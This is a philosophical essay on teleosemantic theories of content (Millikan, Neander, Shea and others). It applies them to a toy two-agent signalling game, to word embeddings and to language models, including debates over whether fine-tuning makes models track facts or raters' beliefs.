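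The producer and the consumer of a signal both have proper functions. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) describes the proper function of a type of thing as what it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. Diving at the sound of a tail slap has the function of getting beavers out of danger, because that is why beavers still do it. The mechanism that produces the slap has the function of helping the diving beavers escape danger.

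We then ask how the consumer managed to perform its function on the occasions that kept it in existence. Millikan calls the answer a Normal explanation and the circumstances it has to mention Normal conditions, with a capital N because they need not be common. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, stresses that only the least detailed Normal explanation counts. For a heart, this mentions a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses, but not the origin of the impulses or the strength of gravity. For the diving beavers, it mentions danger, because diving when there was none wasted their energy.

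The consumer relies on a set of such matches. A slap at a given place and time corresponds to danger at that place and time, so a later slap corresponds to later danger. Millikan calls this rule a semantic mapping. The honeybee's dance has a richer one, in which the length and direction of part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. A signal's content is the condition that the rule pairs with it. In Artiga's wording, a signal R represents a state S if R stands between a suitable producer and consumer, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performed its functions has to mention S.

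In the corridor game, training preserved the mover's habit of detouring on m1 because the detours helped when the corridor was blocked. On Millikan's theory, m1 therefore means that the corridor is blocked at that moment, and m2 means that it is clear. Functional content gave the same result by comparing payoffs with a baseline. Millikan's theory uses no baseline, but it requires a history in which the match between message and corridor explains the mover's success.

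### Why most signals of a kind can be false

Functional content already allowed m1 to be false more often than true, and Millikan's theory doesn't require a signal to be reliable either. Millikan points out that we may blink uselessly many times for each time a blink keeps something out of the eye. Artiga mentions the more extreme case of sperm. A Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function is the presence of an ovum, but very few sperm ever meet one. A signal's rare successes only need to have been valuable enough to keep it in use.

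Suppose we changed the corridor game so that walking into a block lost the pair 60 points instead of earning them nothing, and only one m1 in ten came from a blocked corridor. After an m1, detouring would earn 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 points on average, and going straight would earn 0.1 × (−60) + 0.9 × 6 = −0.6. The mover should therefore keep detouring, and m1 would still mean "blocked" although it was false nine times in ten. Allowing for such errors is a clear advantage over Dretske's early theory, on which a signal has a content only if the signal makes that content certain.

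### Signals that describe and direct

Millikan also accepts the third possible meaning for m1, that the mover should take the detour. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list, which is directive, or as an inventory, which is descriptive. If the shopping list doesn't match what is in the bag, the bag is wrong, but if the inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong.

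Millikan argues that some signals both describe and direct. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks, and they come and eat. The call describes because it can serve its function only if there is food, and it directs because its function is to bring the chicks. The chicks need not form a belief about food, recall that they want some and work out what to do. Millikan therefore thinks such signals are more primitive than a description joined to an instruction. A creature that uses pure descriptions must also be able to combine them with goals.

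The mover can't do this, so m1 fits the pattern well. It means both "the corridor is blocked" and "take the detour", and either content can fail without the other. If the mover ignored m1 and walked into a block, the description would be true but the mover would not have followed the direction. When it detours around a clear corridor, it follows the direction, but the description is false.

Artiga objects that Millikan's theory attributes both descriptive and directive content to far too many representations. By definition, a representation has a consumer that it is supposed to help, and it can help only by enabling the consumer to do something. So every representation has an effect it is supposed to bring about. If that is enough for directive content, then all representations must direct as well as describe. Millikan wants to leave room for pure descriptions, such as many human beliefs.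 One attraction of her proposal was that it might explain how they developed from simpler signals, but Artiga concludes that it can't.

One could reply that a signal has directive content only if it is tied to a particular response. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can serve many different plans, so it has no directive content. But Artiga thinks this reply would leave the belief without descriptive content too, because the theory derives that content from what the consumer needs in order to produce its effects. If there are no particular effects, nothing determines what the consumer needs. The objection hardly matters for m1, which has exactly one response, but it is more serious for a pattern of activation that many later parts of a network use in different ways.

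### What the producer responds to

Other teleosemantic theories begin with the cause of a signal. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske held that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. Indicating is about as strict as carrying information was in his earlier theory, so a signal can't indicate something false. But it can fail to indicate what it is supposed to indicate.

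Dretske noticed a difficulty in 1986 with the magnetic bacteria that Millikan also discusses. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up, away from the low-oxygen water they need, and die. Their internal magnets still correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Because the magnets indicate safe water by indicating the field, selection for indicating safe water was also selection for indicating the field. This makes it hard to justify saying, as we would like to, that the magnets misrepresented where the safe water was.

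Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the nearer signs of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. The scout would not qualify, because it has only its camera. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, though he still held that a signal's content can explain behaviour only if the signal has a history of learning.

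Millikan has a more basic objection. A thing's function is something it does, but whether it carries information depends on how it came about. Karen Neander's theory avoids this by assigning the function to the producer. Responding to red by going into a certain state is something a visual system can do, and selection can favour systems that do it. The state then represents red. Since light from a red object also causes the state, Neander needs a rule to exclude such intermediate causes. On her account, a sensory state R represents C, and not a nearer cause P, if

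1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to the light in order to respond to the object, so R represents something about the object.

### What the frog sees

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it, and philosophers have argued for decades about what the signal from its visual system represents. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, divides a successful catch into steps. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The nervous system responds with a state X, which guides the tongue. The frog catches and swallows the speck, which is an insect, and the meal helps the frog survive and breed. All of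 these steps help explain why frogs still have the mechanism.

For Millikan, X means that there is frog food at that place and time, because the tongue's job is to feed the frog. For Neander, it means that something small, dark and moving is there. The visual system has never been able to detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to it.

Some philosophers have proposed other contents. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties go together. If the frog lives where all its prey are flies, that would be something like "fly". The proposals disagree about which snaps are mistakes:

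| Content of X | Frog snaps at a lead pellet | Frog snaps at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | false | true |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | true | true |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | false | true |
| Fly (Martínez) | false | false |

Millikan's answer explains why snapping was worthwhile. Light and retinal images have never nourished a frog, so her theory excludes these nearer causes from the content without an extra rule. It also lets an animal represent things it can't perceive directly. A tortoise might represent that there is food in some direction, though it can't see that the food is nutritious. Her answer also fits how scientists have described the frog. Withrington notes that Lettvin and colleagues, in their classic study of the frog's eye, write of bug detectors and of frogs being easily "fooled" by small moving objects.

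But eating a fly benefits a frog only if many other conditions hold, such as the fly carrying no fatal infection and no hungry crow standing nearby. Neander objects that Millikan would have to include all these conditions in the signal's content. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of tracking such a specific condition only if it were sensitive to signs of it, and it isn't. That limit seems sensible, but it gives the producer a role in fixing content. It is also hard to see why a limit based on what the eye can detect should exclude infection but allow nutrition, unless we rely on the fact that the specks a frog sees are usually food.

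Paul Pietroski describes a case in which the cause of a brain state is far removed from its benefit. He imagines colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorfs here. But the kimu might never have seen a snorf, and they would eagerly approach a crowd of snorfs if there were a red flag among them. On Neander's theory, the state represents red, which is more plausible. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's answer on the ground that wanting to avoid snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. It is a better reason, but there is little evidence that the kimu climb the hill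 because of it.

Neander also argues from the science of vision. In standard theories of perception, the visual system represents surface features, such as size and movement, before it represents what an object is good for. If we give X the content "food", we leave out the stage that vision scientists are trying to explain. Her own theory doesn't count snapping at a pellet as an error, but it still allows for others. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a brain region, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right kind.

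Withrington combines the two approaches for animal signals. A signal's content must be a condition under which the receiver's response is beneficial, and it must also be one of the causes of the sender's signaling. This would rule out contents like "no snorfs here", since the absence of snorfs doesn't cause the signal. The proposal doesn't fully settle the frog case, because an insect does cause X, and we can still ask whether it does so as an insect or as a small dark thing.

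### Does either side give a definite answer?

Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine which candidate is the content. If every small dark moving thing in the frog's world were a fly, and every fly were a small dark moving thing, snapping at one would be exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so we could describe the mechanism's function either way. Millikan can answer that even if the two properties always occur together, the frog is fed because the thing is a fly, and Neander can answer that the frog's visual system is triggered because the thing is small, dark and moving.

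The problem is that both properties help explain why the mechanism survived. Each theory gets a definite answer by choosing one part of that explanation, and Bergman thinks neither choice is obviously better. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also finds that existing theories fail to solve the problem, but thinks a version of teleosemantics based on explanation can.

Bergman suggests accepting the indeterminacy. X raises the probability of both a speck and an insect, and shooting out the tongue makes sense given either, since specks are usually insects where frogs live. The two contents are compatible, and each has its own standard of correctness, so a signal can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, reaches a similar position by replacing Neander's causes with probabilities. On this view, a state represents whatever it has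 the function of covarying with, which may be several things, and each content serves a different purpose in explaining the animal.

This position is attractive in the case of frogs, but if a signal can be correct in some respects and incorrect in others, we can no longer simply ask how often it is false.

### What m1 means to each side

Suppose again that shadows cause all of the camera's false alarms. The camera reacts to any dark shape across the floor, and it would react to a block and a shadow in the same way.

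On Millikan's theory, m1 means that the corridor is blocked, and it is false half the time. The mover's success also depended on the detour being open, but we don't have to add that to the content of m1. A common reply on Millikan's behalf is that content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and the detour is just as open when the scout sends m2.

If we extend Neander's theory from sensory states to messages, m1 means that there is a dark shape across the corridor. Her second condition excludes the pattern on the camera's sensor as the content. m1 is true when a shadow causes it, and it would be false if a faulty pixel triggered it in a bare, evenly lit corridor. In the game as described, m1 is never false. Dretske's 1988 theory gives much the same result, because given m1, a dark shape is certain and a block is only as likely as not. For m1 to mean "blocked" on his theory, we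 would have to count the absence of shadows as a background condition, which is hard to justify when shadows cause half of all m1 messages.

Both theories predict the same behavior from the scout and the mover. If we painted a dark stripe across the floor, the scout would send m1 and the mover would detour. The theories differ only on whether this would be a mistake. Reading m1 as "dark shape" better predicts when the scout will send it, but reading it as "blocked" better explains why the pair has the message.

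### Training both sides with one loss

Researchers usually train the two agents to reduce a single loss, a number that measures how badly the pair did. This guarantees the cooperation that Millikan requires, because both agents have the same interests.

The shared loss also weakens the case for reading m1 from the scout's side. Suppose engineers had trained the scout on its own to name the shape in front of the camera, and later trained a mover to use the finished messages. The scout would then have had its own task, which it could do perfectly even if no mover used its messages. With a shared loss, it has no such task. Training preserved its response to dark shapes only because the mover then detoured, and detours reduced the loss when there was a block.

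Neander could answer that the frog's eye never had a separate reward for spotting specks either. Selection favoured the eye's response to specks because the tongue then caught food. So a shared loss doesn't refute her theory, but it does mean that any function we give to the scout's response depends on what the mover did with it. This makes "blocked" the more natural content for the message as a whole.

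When all the layers of a network share one loss, Millikan's side has a problem. Take a pattern in an early layer that leads to m1 and so to a detour. If everything after that layer counts as the consumer, the pattern helps only when the corridor is blocked, so it means "blocked". The same holds for every later pattern on the way to m1. But to explain how the network works, we would like to say that the early layers represent edges and the later ones represent shapes. Neander and Peter Schulte make the same complaint about vision. We could treat only the next layer as the consumer, whose job might be to find outlines, but the loss doesn't give any layer its own job. Neander's approach does better because different layers respond to different features of the scene.

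### What a word embedding describes

Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. The algorithm turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a common version, a small network is trained to predict the words around a given word. Given "chasing" in "the dog is chasing the ball", it should predict words like "dog" and "ball". The embeddings are the first layer of the trained network. As *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) explains, they contain the information about words that helped the network with this task, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings.

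Mallory concludes that the embedding of "dog" describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears, rather than facts about dogs. The embedding's consumer is the rest of the network, which uses it to predict neighbouring words. These predictions succeed when the predicted words do tend to occur near "dog", whether or not dogs bark or even exist. The description can be false, for example when a word is rare in the training text and its embedding leads the network to predict neighbours that the word seldom has.

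The mathematics of the algorithm fits this conclusion. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, in the version most people use, training pushes the product of the vectors for a word w and a neighbouring word c towards

log [P(c | w) / P(c)],

minus a constant. This is the quantity that Skyrms uses for informational content, with a neighbouring word in place of a state of the world.

Mallory classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations. The directive content is presumably something like "give these neighbours a high probability", since the embedding causes the rest of the network to do that. Mallory also argues that embeddings satisfy Millikan's requirement of a systematic mapping, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. For example, moving from the embedding of "dog" to that of "cat" corresponds to moving from the usual neighbours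 of "dog" to those of "cat". Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, so knowing what one feature represents would not tell us what the whole embedding does.

A producer-based theory could give a different answer. When the trained network runs, the word "dog" in the input calls up the embedding, which suggests the content "the word here is 'dog'". But if we count the training process as the producer, the embedding is a response to the contexts of "dog" in the training text, and the producer-based and consumer-based theories agree. So the dispute depends partly on which process we count as the producer.

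*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) argues against the idea that embeddings are only records of context. Language models assign fixed embeddings to words before processing a sentence, and words with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The paper takes this as evidence that the embeddings encode a good deal about meaning. It also argues that if these initial vectors lack meaning because they merely record contexts, the later ones must lack it too, because the model's later layers only turn vectors into other vectors.

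On a consumer-based theory, a vector's content depends on what uses it, not on what kind of object it is. Suppose someone trains a new network to sort animals by size using Word2Vec embeddings. The network succeeds when it sorts the animals correctly, so the vector for "dog" could come to represent something about dogs, even though its numbers haven't changed.

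## Can training give a signal a function?

If the vector for "dog" can come to represent something new while its numbers stay the same, the numbers alone don't determine its content. On most teleosemantic theories, content also depends on a history of selection. Philosophers developed these theories for animals with a long line of ancestors, so it isn't obvious that a few weeks of training can give a signal a function as evolution does.

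### Swampman and the accidental network

The classic test of the historical requirement comes from a 1987 paper by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an atom-for-atom copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would and seems to recognise his friends. But it has never evolved or learned anything, so on a historical theory its brain states have no functions and represent nothing. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to such theories.

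David Papineau thinks Swampman doesn't threaten teleosemantics. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an internet forum post, explains that he compares the theory to the claim that water is H₂O. We can imagine a different chemical that behaves exactly like water without refuting that claim, and in the same way, an imaginary man doesn't refute a theory of how representation works in the real world.

The post also describes what we would have to accept if we dropped the history requirement. Gas atoms pass through so many arrangements that somewhere, at some moment, a patch of gas will spell out "1+1=2". If looking optimised for accuracy is enough for a thing to have content, then this patch of gas means that one plus one is two. A commenter suggests requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman's brain has and the gas lacks. But the commenter admits that several consumers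 might fit the same producer, and without past selection it is hard to choose between them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the test to networks. Suppose developers train a language model, M1, in the usual way. A second model, M2, gets random starting weights that happen to match M1's trained weights exactly, so the two models assign the same probabilities to every possible output. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that M1's internal states can represent things in the world but M2's can't. Nothing in M2's past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures, so its states have no standard they could fail to meet. Even brief further training would begin to supply one.

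To run the same test on the corridor game, suppose a second scout and mover get random weights that happen to match those of the trained pair. They send the same messages, take the same detours and average the same 5 points. The message m1 still has the vector (1, −0.58) and influences the second mover as much as it influences the first. But it has no functional content in the second pair, because functional content requires an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains.

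Now suppose we start training the second pair. Its code is already as good as the camera allows, so training has nothing to improve, yet m1 comes to mean that the corridor is blocked. The difference is that training would now correct a fault in the code that would previously have remained.

An ordinary copy of M1, however, shares M1's history. When a company copies M1 onto a thousand servers, each copy has its weights because training produced those weights in M1.

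### Can a theory do without history?

Some philosophers have tried to explain content with functions that don't depend on history. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation. On his theory, a toad's brain state represents prey if some system in the toad is disposed to correct the state whenever it fails to match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay derives them from benefits, so that the state represents prey if carrying information about prey would contribute to the toad's fitness.

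Hundertmark argues that both theories face a dilemma. Each relies on what a system is disposed to do, so each must specify under which conditions. If we take the actual conditions, content disappears too easily. In a pitch-dark room, nobody's visual system can correct a state that fails to match the surroundings, so on Schroeder's theory a visual hallucination in the dark would have no content. An animal that keepers shelter and breed artificially may be unable to do anything that adds to its fitness. On Nanay's theory, it would then lack the representations that distinguish actions from mere movements.

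The other option is to consider only standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because we don't count the wrapping as standard. We can set aside the dark room and the keepers in the same way. But then we have to say what makes conditions standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that conditions are standard when everything works as designed, which for an organism means as selection shaped it to work. This answer makes the theory depend on history after all.

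The same thing happens in the corridor game. We might say that m1 means "blocked" because the mover would do well if m1 coincided with blocks. But if a caretaker locked the detour, the mover would no longer do well, so m1 would mean nothing until someone unlocked the detour. If we reply that the detour is normally open, we probably mean that it was open during training.

Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to define functions by what things of a certain type do, instead of by the dispositions of individual things. But then we have to say what makes two brain states belong to the same type, which Nanay doubts anyone can do without circularity.

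Critics of historical theories often complain that we rarely know the history that is supposed to determine what an animal's representations mean. This complaint has less force for networks, because developers can keep the training data, the loss at every step and saved copies of the weights.

### Learning as a source of functions

Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* keeps the historical requirement but allows the history to be short. Shea's term is task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if

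1. the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and
2. someone designed the system to produce it, or its effects have helped to stabilise the system's tendency to produce it, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own persistence.

An internal state then gets its content from whatever relation to the world, such as carrying information, explains how the system achieves the outcome.

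Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recommend this approach for artificial systems, which did not evolve biologically. On Shea's theory, Swampman has no settled content at first, but acquires some as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works.

The scout and the mover meet both conditions. They handle both camera readings, and reward stabilised their code. It is less clear that every kind of training provides the right sort of feedback, or that the feedback concerns the right things.

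### Does gradient descent select anything?

Most networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight w would affect the loss L, and then changes the weight by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent works on a single network and adjusts it.

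Some training is closer to natural selection. Agents that learn from reward, with urns or with REINFORCE, select among the messages and acts they try. When a language model learns to predict text, the algorithm raises the probability of the token that actually came next, so the model doesn't have to try anything.

The difference probably matters less than it seems. The derivative in the formula compares the network with slightly different networks that nobody has built, and training moves towards the better ones. A weight's effect on the loss therefore helps explain why the weight has its value, which is the kind of explanation a function needs. Shea's definition requires only that feedback stabilise an outcome, with or without rival variants. Developers also compare finished models and keep the best, which is selection in the ordinary sense.

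But training doesn't give a function to everything it produces. Lowe and colleagues' agents sent informative messages even when scrambling kept the messages from reaching anyone, so the messages can't have persisted because of the information they carried. Before we say that a pattern of activation has a function, we need evidence that it persisted because the information it carries lowered the loss.

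### What does predicting text select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for carrying that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition. People write about the world they live in, so their texts carry information about it, and the model's states carry information about the texts. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium.

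The second requirement is harder to meet. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of texts, a stage called pre-training. The model succeeds if it predicts the right token, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting tokens the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

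They argue that training should favour states that track situations. Possible descriptions vastly outnumber the situations they describe, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict many different texts with fewer resources than a model that memorises them.

The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the function of these states is to carry information about the board. They accept that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules, and that pre-training probably gives states this kind of function only in limited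 domains.

Even the game of Othello leaves some doubt. The moves so far determine the position of every piece, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list of moves. Williams (2025) warns more generally, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, that the arrangement of a model's states may match some structure in the world only because it matches a second structure, such as a pattern in language, which explains the model's success more directly.

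Ordinary text contains mistakes, which adds another difficulty. If most writers repeat a false story about a famous person, a model lowers its loss by predicting the false story. Pre-training favours states that track whatever shapes the text, including both the facts and people's mistaken beliefs about them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words appear together. Mallory reached a similar conclusion about word embeddings. The question is still open for large models, and one way to make progress is to study models small enough to measure properly. Dalla Riva (2026) uses small language models as "laboratory organisms" for this purpose in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in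 Large Language Models*.

### Does fine-tuning select for facts or for beliefs?

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model to make it a helpful assistant. The first version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* relied heavily on this stage, particularly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. The published version, which came out three years later in 2026, gave the argument from pre-training a larger role. But fine-tuning still provides the more straightforward case.

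Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a simplified example. Judges see pairs of responses and pick the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then raises the probability of the chosen responses and lowers that of the others, while limiting how far the model departs from its original behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states that survive this process do so because they carry information about the facts. Such a state can then be wrong, so a model that sometimes makes things up could still have states whose function is to track the facts.

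The ICML paper replies that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of outputs. The reward depends on what the raters think is true, so if they all share a misconception, the algorithm rewards it.

A change to the corridor game makes the dispute more precise. In the original game, the payoff depends on whether the corridor is really blocked. Suppose instead that an engineer sets the payoff by looking at the camera image. If the corridor looks blocked, the pair gets 6 for a detour and 0 for going straight. If it looks clear, the pair gets 2 for a detour and 6 for going straight. The corridor looks blocked half the time, so without messages the mover would do best to detour always, for an average of 4. A detour on m1 always earns 6, whether a block or a shadow makes the corridor look blocked. This beats the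 baseline of 4 in both states, so the functional content of m1 is "blocked or merely looks blocked", and m1 is never false.

The scout, the mover and their code are the same as before. Only the source of the reward has changed, and the content has changed with it. An engineer who relies on the image is like a judge who relies on belief, so the ICML paper seems to be right on this point. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers reward the judges' verdicts only as a means to accuracy. That may well be true, but the algorithm uses only the verdicts.

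Not all rewards depend on someone's beliefs in this way. If a computer runs the code that a model writes and checks whether it works, the reward depends on what the code does. The argument that the signal has content about the world is stronger in that case.

Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). Grindrod argues that pre-training usually takes more computing power, time and money than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning isn't the reason today's models are so impressive, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive an output is and whether it has meaning are separate questions, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems correct. Fine-tuning may also give a state a function while leaving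 most of the state unchanged, just as training could give m1 a content without changing the second pair's code.

Grindrod prefers to start from theories of language rather than theories of mind. An assistant's words belong to a language that people already use, so they can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model represents anything. This is a plausible account of the word "uranium" in a chatbot's answer, but it doesn't apply to m1 or to an activation vector, because neither belongs to an existing language.

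In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant offers another candidate for the content, a class of appropriate text that the model's makers define. According to Ruyant, large language models don't represent the world directly, and people mostly use them to generate fictitious members of that class.

### Functions that come from use

If accuracy is the standard only because developers and users want it, we could let their purposes fix the functions directly. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes this. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only text prediction. A component's function is what it does to help the system perform its deployment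 function. If it helps by carrying information about grapefruits, carrying that information is its function.

Engineers don't know what most parts of a large network do, and the philosopher Hurshman has argued that these parts therefore can't get functions from anyone's intentions. The conference paper offers Roman concrete as a counterexample. The concrete lasts unusually well in seawater, and certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The paper argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans didn't know about it, because that was how the minerals contributed to the durability the Romans wanted.

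Deployment functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, as etiological functions do. The paper claims that they also suit the aims of interpretability research. People who look inside a model usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks we now use it for, whatever training rewarded. On this view, the parts of the accidental model M2 can have functions just as M1's can, provided someone puts M2 to the same use.

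A user's intention can therefore change what an activation means. Suppose a photographer borrows the scout to look for dark shapes on floors. For this purpose, m1 is useful because it carries information about dark shapes, so it represents dark shapes. For the owner of the mover, m1 still represents a block, even though the weights are the same. But an intention can't make a state represent something it carries no information about. If someone uses a chatbot to pick winning lottery numbers, none of its states represents the winning numbers, because none carries information about the draw.

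We accept that an artefact's function can depend on who uses it. The same stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. This is more awkward when many people use one model at once. If an assistant gives a student and a novelist the same wrong date, the internal state behind it may have failed the student but served the novelist well.

The proposal may also face Hundertmark's dilemma. A component gets its function by contributing to the system's purpose, but a component that misrepresents is failing to contribute. The paper refers to a component's "characteristic contribution", so presumably contributing in normal cases is enough, but then we have to say which cases are normal. Users' expectations, such as that the detour is open, can settle some of this, but users have no expectations about the inside of a network.

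The next table applies the three main views to three systems. The last system is the original scout and mover, whose reward depends on the corridor itself.

| | Next-token predictor | Fine-tuned assistant | Scout and mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The world, but probably only in limited domains such as games | The world, where fine-tuning rewarded accuracy | m1 means "blocked" |
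| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Co-occurrence statistics | Human beliefs | m1 means "blocked", since no one's beliefs set the reward |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | Depends on the use, for example facts if people use it to answer factual questions | Facts, if people use it to answer factual questions | m1 means "blocked" if the pair's purpose is to get past the corridor |

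### Does the answer change any prediction?

M1 and M2 behave alike, and they would respond alike if we altered their activations. If we knew all the effects of the weights, learning which model had a history would not help us predict future behaviour. Critics make the same complaint about historical theories of animal minds, in which content seems to have no causal power.

In practice, nobody can work out all the effects of a large model's weights, so knowing how developers trained it is a useful guide. If judges rewarded a common misconception, we should expect the model to repeat it, even if its users want the truth. The model would be making an error by the standard of its deployment function, but we would expect that error because of its training history. The conference paper lists predicting failures among the aims of interpretability, so etiological functions are more relevant to those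 aims than the paper allows. Deployment functions are better for explaining how a component supports a present use.

One could try to test whether fine-tuned states track the facts or the judges' beliefs by choosing questions that the judges consistently got wrong. Suppose the model's answers and internal states follow the judges. According to the ICML paper, the states correctly represent what the judges believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the states misrepresent the facts. We would learn a good deal about the model from the experiment, but both sides could accept the result.

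In a blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory of content for networks may differ substantially from the best theory for animals. They expect any good theory to distinguish content from correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles and help us predict what happens when we intervene on them. Knowing the vehicles' history does little to help with that prediction. They also raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly alien, because a model may track features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as people do. If so, "the facts" and "human beliefs" may both be poor descriptions of what its states represent.

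### Profiles instead of a verdict

Two 2026 papers replace the yes-or-no question with a more detailed description. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) objects to the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can distinguish it from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to the topic later. These abilities rest on what Rhee calls a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social uses.

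Training turns the traces that people's profiles leave in text into numerical relations between vectors, but it gives a language model no perceptions or memories of Paris. Rhee therefore thinks models may have a derivative kind of reference, which lacks much of what people have but still lets a model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. This is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict on whether models refer. But knowing what a model can and can't do with a name isn't enough to determine when one of its internal states is false, so we would still need an account of function.

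In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) examines how an error could be discovered, without offering a theory of content. Reynolds studies "arrangements", each made up of a model and the records, tools, sensors and reviewers available for a given task. An arrangement's profile lists the routes by which facts can affect its output. Some of this influence is inherited, because people corrected many of the texts before the model trained on them. Other routes are live, so new facts can still affect the output.

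An arrangement has corrective control if it can detect and repair a new error. This requires evidence that reaches the arrangement, a check sufficiently independent of the original output, a way to trace the discrepancy to its source, and a revision that improves the output. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a language model that has learned what such reports look like. But repeated measurements and standard samples can expose the instrument's mistakes, and the language model has no such check.

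This approach yields predictions that could fail, unlike the theories of function. Letting a model look up documents should help most with tasks that need records. Having it compare several of its own answers should help most where those answers are inconsistent. Feedback from human preferences should improve conversation before it improves accuracy. If every addition helped equally with every task, that would count against the approach. Reynolds also sets a harder test, in which the approach must predict results for new combinations of routes and tasks better than a simpler model based only on what information the arrangement has.

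The scout and the mover have a live route, because the camera lets a new block affect the next message. They have no corrective control, because neither can find out that a shadow caused an m1. A second camera at a different angle could reveal the mistake, and if the scout learned to use it, the pair could avoid some needless detours. With or without the second camera, m1 would mean that the corridor is blocked.

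## When does an activation inside a network represent something?

We could give m1 a content because we chose the states and payoffs of the corridor game ourselves. With a pattern of activation in a large network, we may know how developers trained the network and still have no idea which property the pattern helps it to deal with. Researchers therefore need tests that they can run on the network itself. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers commonly place on representation and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property if

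1. the activations carry information about the property,
2. the network uses that information for its task, and
3. the activations could misrepresent the property.

Harding calls these criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

### How each criterion becomes a test

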